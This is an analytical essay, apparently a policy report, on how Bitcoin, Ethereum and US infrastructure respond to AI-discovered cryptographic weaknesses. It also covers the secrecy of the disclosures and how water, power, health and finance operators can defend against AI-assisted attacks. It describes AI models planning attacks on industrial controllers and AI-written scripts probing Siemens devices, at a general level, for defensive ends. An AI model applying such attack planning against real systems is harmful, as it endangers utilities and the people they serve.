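Valsorda recommends starting with key exchange, since attackers can record traffic today and decrypt it later. Most owners can do this by installing current software that offers the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM. Over half of Cloudflare's human traffic already used post-quantum key exchange in October 2025. Engineers kept the elliptic curve in the hybrid in case ML-KEM, the new lattice method, failed. If the curve fails instead, ML-KEM still protects the recordings, and the companies that moved early will have protected more than a year of traffic from an attack they had not expected.

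If 256-bit curves are weak, however, a hybrid's security depends on ML-KEM alone, and ML-KEM relies on the structured lattices that Anthropic now trusts less for the long term. The two discoveries are unrelated, but together they make a fallback such as HQC more urgent than either would alone.

Upgrading signatures will take longer, because a new certificate protects a site only once browsers stop accepting the old kind. Valsorda's plan uses ML-DSA wherever an organisation controls both ends of a connection, and otherwise falls back on RSA-3072 or P-384, which much existing equipment can already handle.

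Soghoian fears that organisations will try to do all this at once. Governments and companies spent years planning and testing their repairs to the year-2000 date bug, but this migration could be as large with little planning or testing. Hurried changes can take important systems down, and Soghoian cites the recent FAA outage as an example of what network changes can do. The advisory surprised Schneier for a different reason, which is that the post-quantum methods are all relatively new.

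### Bitcoin's developers set a date for drafts

Bitcoin and Ethereum both sign payments with secp256k1, a 256-bit elliptic curve that fits the NSA's description, although the agency did not name it. The price of bitcoin fell sharply after the announcement.

On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers promised to make post-quantum signatures their top priority (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026, *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*). They intend to draft proposals by the end of January 2027, including a signature scheme, the changes that let Bitcoin's payment conditions use it, and at least one new type of output. The signers include Pieter Wuille, Matt Corallo, Murch, and Jonas Nick, who helped develop the SHRINCS signature. They signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users.

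Despite its urgency, the developers' statement left open how fast Bitcoin would migrate and did not mention freezing coins, the most divisive question. If the signature then took as long to activate as Taproot did, and owners had the five years BIP 361 allows to move their coins, the migration would still end in late 2033, as it would have before the warning. Chaincode's emergency schedule, counted from the end of January, would activate the signature by about August 2027.

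Still, nine prominent Bitcoin developers now have a common date for drafts, which they did not have in November. In 2025 Corallo argued for adding signatures immediately and postponing the argument over seizing coins, and the statement follows that order. This could save time, as Speedy Trial did for Taproot, by separating the part that most people accept from the part they don't.

The signers, who were responsible for protecting a currency, wrote that they knew of no concrete attack and had only public information. Some readers misunderstood that information. When someone on the forum asked whether AI might break Bitcoin's cryptography before the network could upgrade, another member replied that the relevant threat was a quantum computer, although the agencies had listed the AI companies' discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computers.

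A proposal such as hayashi1225's would also miss an attack run on ordinary computers, because its warning depends on a count of logical qubits. The bounty that BitMEX's researchers proposed would work better, because it reacts to any theft from an address with no known private key, however the thief found the key. But it relies on the discoverer wanting to claim the money. In this case two companies made the discoveries and told the government, which is unlikely to have wanted them to reveal their success by emptying a public address.

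Ethereum has even more to replace than Bitcoin. The NSA's list covers Ethereum's account signatures, and its entry for pairing-based cryptography covers the validators' BLS signatures and the KZG commitments that protect rollup data. When the Ethereum Foundation reviews its 2029 deadline in January 2027, it will have to consider the risk that AI finds weaknesses in this cryptography, which cannot be predicted from progress in quantum hardware.

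### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have also restricted their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

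The argument for withholding the details is that anyone who knew the attack could try it at once, while a hospital or a payment network would need years to replace the methods it breaks. Bitcoin's developers also withheld details of the signature bug behind BIP 66 and the coin-creating bug of 2018.

Those precedents worked because the developers had a repair ready that operators could install without knowing the real reason for it. A migration to new cryptography needs decisions from thousands of organisations and, on a blockchain, from every owner. They have to weigh its cost against a danger whose size they do not know. Valsorda's advice depends on whether the attack affects only 256-bit curves, and an owner who trusts Prince's first post would not use RSA-3072 as a stopgap.

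The warning also helps attackers somewhat. It reveals that a weakness exists and that current AI models can find one, and the NSA's list suggests where to look. Cryptographers showed in November how much a small hint can reveal. Gagliardoni (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* that a couple of people who had seen the lattice paper early posted a hash of its title, so that they could later prove they had known. A hash can't be reversed, but others found the title within minutes by hashing likely titles until one matched.

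The secrecy around Babbush and colleagues' quantum attack lasted only about three months before an independent team published a comparable design. A similar delay would help owners who can change their key exchange with a software update, but it would be far too short for Bitcoin to upgrade.

Babbush and colleagues provided a zero-knowledge proof that their attack was real, which the AI companies have not done. A company could demonstrate an attack that runs on ordinary computers by publishing a private key it had recovered on a curve somewhat larger than any publicly broken. Outsiders would then know that the attack was real and could estimate how much computation it would need to break P-256. Publishing the key would also confirm to rivals that elliptic curves are the right target, which the companies may not want to reveal.

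Soghoian's main complaint is about who has the information. NIST sets the civilian standards but gave no technical details. The most useful hints came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because part of its job is to break codes. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the findings have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they disclosed them.

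Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. If so, an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed migration. There is no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could settle the question. In August 2015 the agency advised against spending much on a move to elliptic curves, which could raise suspicion. But the cost of migrating twice was reason enough for that advice, and the agency went on approving P-384.

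On 7 December Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA was considering much wider controls. AI company staff might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

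Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, because code-breaking is a matter of national security. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made the point more mildly in their statement, saying that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

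The harm from the pause depends on how far behind the others are. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the lead. During that time the American companies have also not been testing whether the same models can break RSA-3072 and P-384, the stopgaps the NSA recommends.

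The proposed clearances would make it harder to share research findings with open projects. Reuters' other source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Bitcoin's and Ethereum's developers live in many countries and discuss proposals in public, so a government that wanted to tell them which curve had failed could not tell them all in confidence.

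## Preparing power, water, health and finance systems for attacks that use AI

New cryptography will not protect a water utility whose pump controllers can be reached from the internet and still use a factory-set password. In July 2026 hackers disrupted US water systems through programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts reported attacks in at least seven states, while The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* describes intrusions at dozens of utilities in at least 12 states. US agencies had warned that month that hackers linked to Iran were targeting such controllers.

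The damage was small. Sabin (2026) writes in the Axios report *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that water pressure changed in some towns and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply.

Neither account shows that the July attackers used AI. But in August, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools to probe Siemens controllers. Security specialists told Sabin that AI has reduced the time and skill hackers need to get into such systems, because they no longer have to buy a controller or read its manuals to learn how it works. The specialists said the methods of getting in have not changed.

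*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, which the security company Frenos published in October. Three of the models produced a complete plan in about 90 percent of attempts. The best foreign model that anyone can download scored 36.2 percent, and the best American one 5.2 percent. The researchers gave the models information about the targets and did not ask them to carry out the plans, so the test does not measure successful attacks. Frenos also sells security testing and did not name the models. But the software guiding the models was simple, and a better version might have raised the scores.

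### Old equipment and few specialists

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81 percent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony from the government's audit office, describes staff shortages and old control equipment that often cannot run modern security software. Owners may keep such equipment for 10 to 20 years or more. A utility with little money also has to meet clean water rules first, which leaves less of its budget for security.

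CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by three security specialists, states that about 80 percent of water systems lack basic protections. That figure comes from a senator's press release and is probably rough. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general has firmer figures from a 2024 assessment of 1,062 systems that each served at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, about one in eleven, which together served 26.6 million people. That is a poor result because utilities of this size can afford specialists.

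Brian Proctor, who heads Frenos, told The Record that most users of these controllers don't know theirs are on the internet, because an outside supplier connected them.

Slow patching is common in every sector. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Multiplying the percentage fixed by the median number of flaws gives about four fixes in each year, which suggests organisations were already fixing as many as they could. The calculation is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reaches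 a similar conclusion by comparing the rising number of flaw reports with stagnant repair work. The Verizon data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding thousands of flaws.

Hospitals depend on outside suppliers. In February 2024 criminals shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, and many American pharmacies and hospitals could not bill insurers normally for weeks. The attackers used a stolen password to log in through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. Banks have more specialists and stricter supervision than hospitals or water utilities, but they also rely on outside software.

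### Who can make an owner act

Federal civilian agencies have the shortest deadlines. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets each deadline by whether the machine faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw in the most dangerous combinations, and 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade in the others, according to 陳 (2026) in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a report on a Taiwanese technology site. The old rules usually gave them two to three weeks for exploited flaws. An agency that cannot fix a flaw in three days must disable the machine or take it off the internet, according to Satter (2026) in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

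CISA encourages infrastructure owners to follow the same schedule but does not require them to. One of its officials told AFCEA, a military communications association, that CISA's authority covers only federal civilian agencies. Even for those agencies, the previous directive had no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

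The rules for the four sectors differ widely:

- **Power.** An industry body, NERC, writes binding security standards for the interconnected grid under federal oversight. They give operators 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing without it. Many local distribution networks fall outside these standards.
- **Water.** Systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years and certify to the EPA that they have done so. For smaller ones this is voluntary. More than 70 percent of the systems that the EPA inspected from September 2023 into 2024 were breaking the basic requirements.
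- **Health.** The US security rule for patient data, written in 2003, set no number of days for installing a patch. In January 2025 the health department proposed 15 days for critical ones.
- **Finance.** US banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. An EU law that took effect in January 2025 also requires financial companies to test their defences and report major incidents.

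In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. States and water companies challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October. After a later review, the EPA concluded that its powers over wastewater and small drinking-water systems had significant gaps.

Two senators have since proposed the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year for water security. *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that more federal oversight has to come with more money. If the money were divided equally among all community water systems, each would get about $12,000, far too little to hire a specialist. But fewer than 10 percent of the systems supply 84 percent of customers, and dividing the money among those alone would give each more than $120,000.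 The small systems would still need someone else to do the work. According to Water Online (2026), the association of large water utilities wants help without burdensome new regulation.

### Five questions for each case

The table compares infrastructure with the three migrations and with the repair of the year-2000 date fault, known as Y2K.

| Case | Is a replacement ready? | Who can compel its use? | Can outsiders see who has upgraded? | Would anyone notice the attack's arrival? | What does changing too early cost? |
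|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin signatures | No; drafts due by the end of January 2027 | Nobody now; BIP 361 would refuse old signatures | Yes, on the blockchain | Perhaps only as unexplained thefts | Fewer payments per block, possibly frozen coins |
| Ethereum | Partly; full protection due by December 2029 | The network can exclude validators, but not hurry account owners | Yes, on the blockchain | Perhaps only as thefts or forged votes | Immature software that guards every account |
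| NIST migration | Yes for most uses, since August 2024 | Governments for their agencies, browser makers for websites | For websites, but not for internal systems | No, if the attacker only reads recorded traffic | Larger data, and a second migration if the method fails |
| Y2K | Yes, a separate repair for each program | Owners and their regulators | Mainly from owners' own reports | Yes, everybody knew the date | Very little, since an early repair worked as well as a late one |
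| Infrastructure facing AI | No single one | Depends on the sector; nobody for small water systems | Rarely | Yes if a pump stops, often not if the attacker is only exploring | Outages from failed updates, and money taken from clean water or patient care |

The past migrations are most useful as lessons in how to compel upgrades and check that they happened. Water utilities certify their own assessments, and Bitcoin's miners showed with BIP 66 that such statements can be unreliable. The inspector general's review of 1,062 water systems did not rely on the owners' statements, and a regulator could repeat that kind of check every month. CISA already requires federal agencies to let it scan their internet-facing machines.

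Pressure from lenders may be a water utility's nearest equivalent to Chrome's pressure on websites. *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings* (Geller, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch gives more weight to how well an organisation withstands an attack than to whether it prevents one. A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive, so a utility would have a reason to prepare even if Congress passed no legislation. This applies only to utilities that borrow on the bond market, and few of the smallest do.

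Noticing an attack helps other owners only if the victim reports it. A 2022 law requires infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the requirement takes effect only once CISA finalizes a detailed rule. In July, CISA expected to finish the rule by September (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). On 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Hinchman told Congress that, without such reporting, the full scope of incidents is unknown.

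### What Y2K had that these sectors lack

Many older programs stored the year as two digits. On 1 January 2000 an unrepaired pension program would have subtracted 35 from 00 and calculated that somebody born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Owners knew the fault and the date in advance, and could test a repair by setting a machine's clock forward. They also had money for the work. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates for the whole world ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

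Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and Russia spent far less and also had few problems, and that many American schools were not ready. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers, or used imported software that its makers had already repaired. Some missed faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages after the new year, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

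Both sides are probably partly right. Some of the money certainly went on unimportant programs, which their owners could have repaired after they failed. But nobody can say how bad January 2000 would have been if banks and power companies had not repaired their software.

Whatever the answer, Italy's experience is a poor argument for waiting now. Unlike a date fault, attackers seek out systems whose owners skipped the repair, and AI makes those systems easier to find.

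The rush to replace cryptography after the December warning could become the kind of upgrade Soghoian fears, like Y2K but without the years of planning. The lack of information is a bigger difference from Y2K than the lack of time. In 1998 any programmer could learn exactly what the fault was and test for it, but a hospital told to hurry in December 2026 does not know which algorithm has failed or how badly.

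### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in an AI model and becoming widely available an *adaptation buffer*. The first model to reach a given level is very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it falls fast. Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Governments therefore cannot permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, out of circulation. They can see it coming, though, and use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build new abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery.

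Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by having companies keep new models private for a time and having researchers get better at forecasting which abilities will arrive next, so that preparation starts sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a related argument a little earlier. As more developers become able to build advanced models, it gets harder to control who has them, so society also has to reduce the harm each AI capability does once it has spread. The paper divides this work into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a water utility, avoidance would mean stopping a model from writing the attack script, defence would mean taking the controller off the internet, and remedy would mean running the pumps by hand.

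Some people object because they want strict and lasting limits on access to AI models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that such controls are extremely expensive, and that nuclear controls were enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. There is no similar bottleneck once someone has published a model's files.

Toner herself raises the more serious objection that the buffer may be too short. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The table compares some common steps with a 12-month buffer.

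| Step | Time it takes | Fits in 12 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix or disconnect an exposed machine | 3 days, under CISA's strictest deadline | Yes |
| Fully fix a flaw that attackers already use | 43 days (median) | Usually, if a patch exists |
| Repeat a water system's risk assessment | Once every 5 years | Only for some systems |
| Write the federal incident-reporting rule | Over 4½ years, and unfinished | No |
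| Replace industrial control equipment | 10 to 20 years or more | No |

A buffer is useful for disconnecting controllers, changing passwords and patching, but owners have to start replacing equipment long before anyone can forecast the particular attack.

A buffer also shrinks while the information stays secret. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the success of defensive measures depends on the time between a company telling the government about an ability and malicious users getting it. That time is of little use to owners who cannot learn what they need to fix, as in December 2026.

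### Early access, new code and agreed triggers

Early access to powerful models, as in Project Glasswing, suits organisations that write their own software and employ people to repair it. A town with one part-time computer technician could not act on a list of flaws, and changing a default password doesn't require a model that can find new flaws. Such a town would benefit more from free practical help. The White House and the state of Texas have started a pilot in which security companies find and address weaknesses in water systems at no cost to the utilities. The three specialists in CyberScoop call the effort well intentioned but argue that it does not deal with the underlying causes.

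Defenders also need a safe way to share what they have seen. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure associations asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal of the law under which companies share such information.

AI could also rewrite old programs in safer languages. Many industrial systems run software written in C, which lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use such mistakes to take control. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70 percent of their serious flaws to errors in handling memory, most of which newer languages such as Rust prevent. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to translate C programs into Rust automatically.

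Translating a program is difficult because the new version has to reproduce behaviour nobody wrote down. Bitcoin's developers missed such behaviour when they changed the client's database, and the chain split in March 2013. A similar mistake in a rewritten pump controller might stop the water, and the owner may have no spare plant to test it on. Often only the manufacturer has the original code, and some manufacturers no longer exist. Rewriting is most promising for widely used programs with thorough tests, where one good translation protects many owners.

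A third idea is to agree on a date or a trigger in advance. CISA's directive already works like a trigger, since an agency knows before a flaw appears which combination of facts will set a three-day deadline. A regulator could do the same with AI, for example by requiring utilities to disconnect exposed controllers within 30 days once any model plans industrial attacks successfully nine times out of ten.

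Based on Frenos's results, that trigger would have been met by October 2026. Waiting until a freely downloadable model reached the same score would leave no buffer. The trigger also depends on a test that everybody trusts, and a company's results for unnamed models on its own exercises would not qualify. Somebody would also have to enforce the agreed consequences, whereas Ethereum's developers kept postponing the difficulty bomb.

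### Whether the comparison with the migrations holds

Preparing for quantum attacks is probably a limited guide to preparing for attacks that use AI. Q-day is a single threshold. Once a machine can break a 256-bit key, everyone knows which systems are at risk, and owners who have replaced the vulnerable methods no longer face that threat. AI models, however, improve every few months, and a defence that was adequate against one may fail against the next.

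A quantum computer threatens public-key cryptography, while an attacker can use AI to write a convincing email to a hospital clerk, search a supplier's code for flaws or study how a pump controller works. No equivalent of ML-KEM protects against all of these attacks. Defenders can use AI too, so its overall effect is harder to predict than a quantum computer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the balance between attack and defence uncertain, and describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

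The timing also differs. Nobody has a code-breaking quantum computer, but hackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers by August 2026, so many utilities can no longer prepare before the first attack.

These objections are strong reasons not to copy the form of the migrations, with one standard and one final date. They are weaker reasons to avoid the ordinary work that the migrations require. An owner who wants to replace an algorithm first has to find every machine that uses it, and a list of machines is just as useful when a patch comes out for a controller. Equipment built for cryptographic agility is probably easier to repair in other ways too. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that operators need to see what is happening in their industrial systems before they add AI to them. Lee's company, Dragos,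 sells such monitoring, but owners who do not know that their controllers are online plainly need it or something like it.

Preparation for one threat may already have helped against another in the case of hybrid key exchange.

General readiness has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that a central list of every utility's weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. Equipment that accepts new software easily can also accept malicious software unless it checks signatures properly, and a quantum computer could forge those signatures. Making lists can also take the place of repairs, as the federal agencies' slow start on cryptography suggests.

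The ability to work without computers helps against almost any attack. After hackers reached a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, its staff stopped pumping at one station and ran the system by hand. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to replace more of the people who could do this. They compare the present rush to adopt AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet without preparing for the attacks that followed. Keeping staff who can run a plant by hand is a yearly expense, and a utility that cannot afford a security specialist may struggle to pay for it too.
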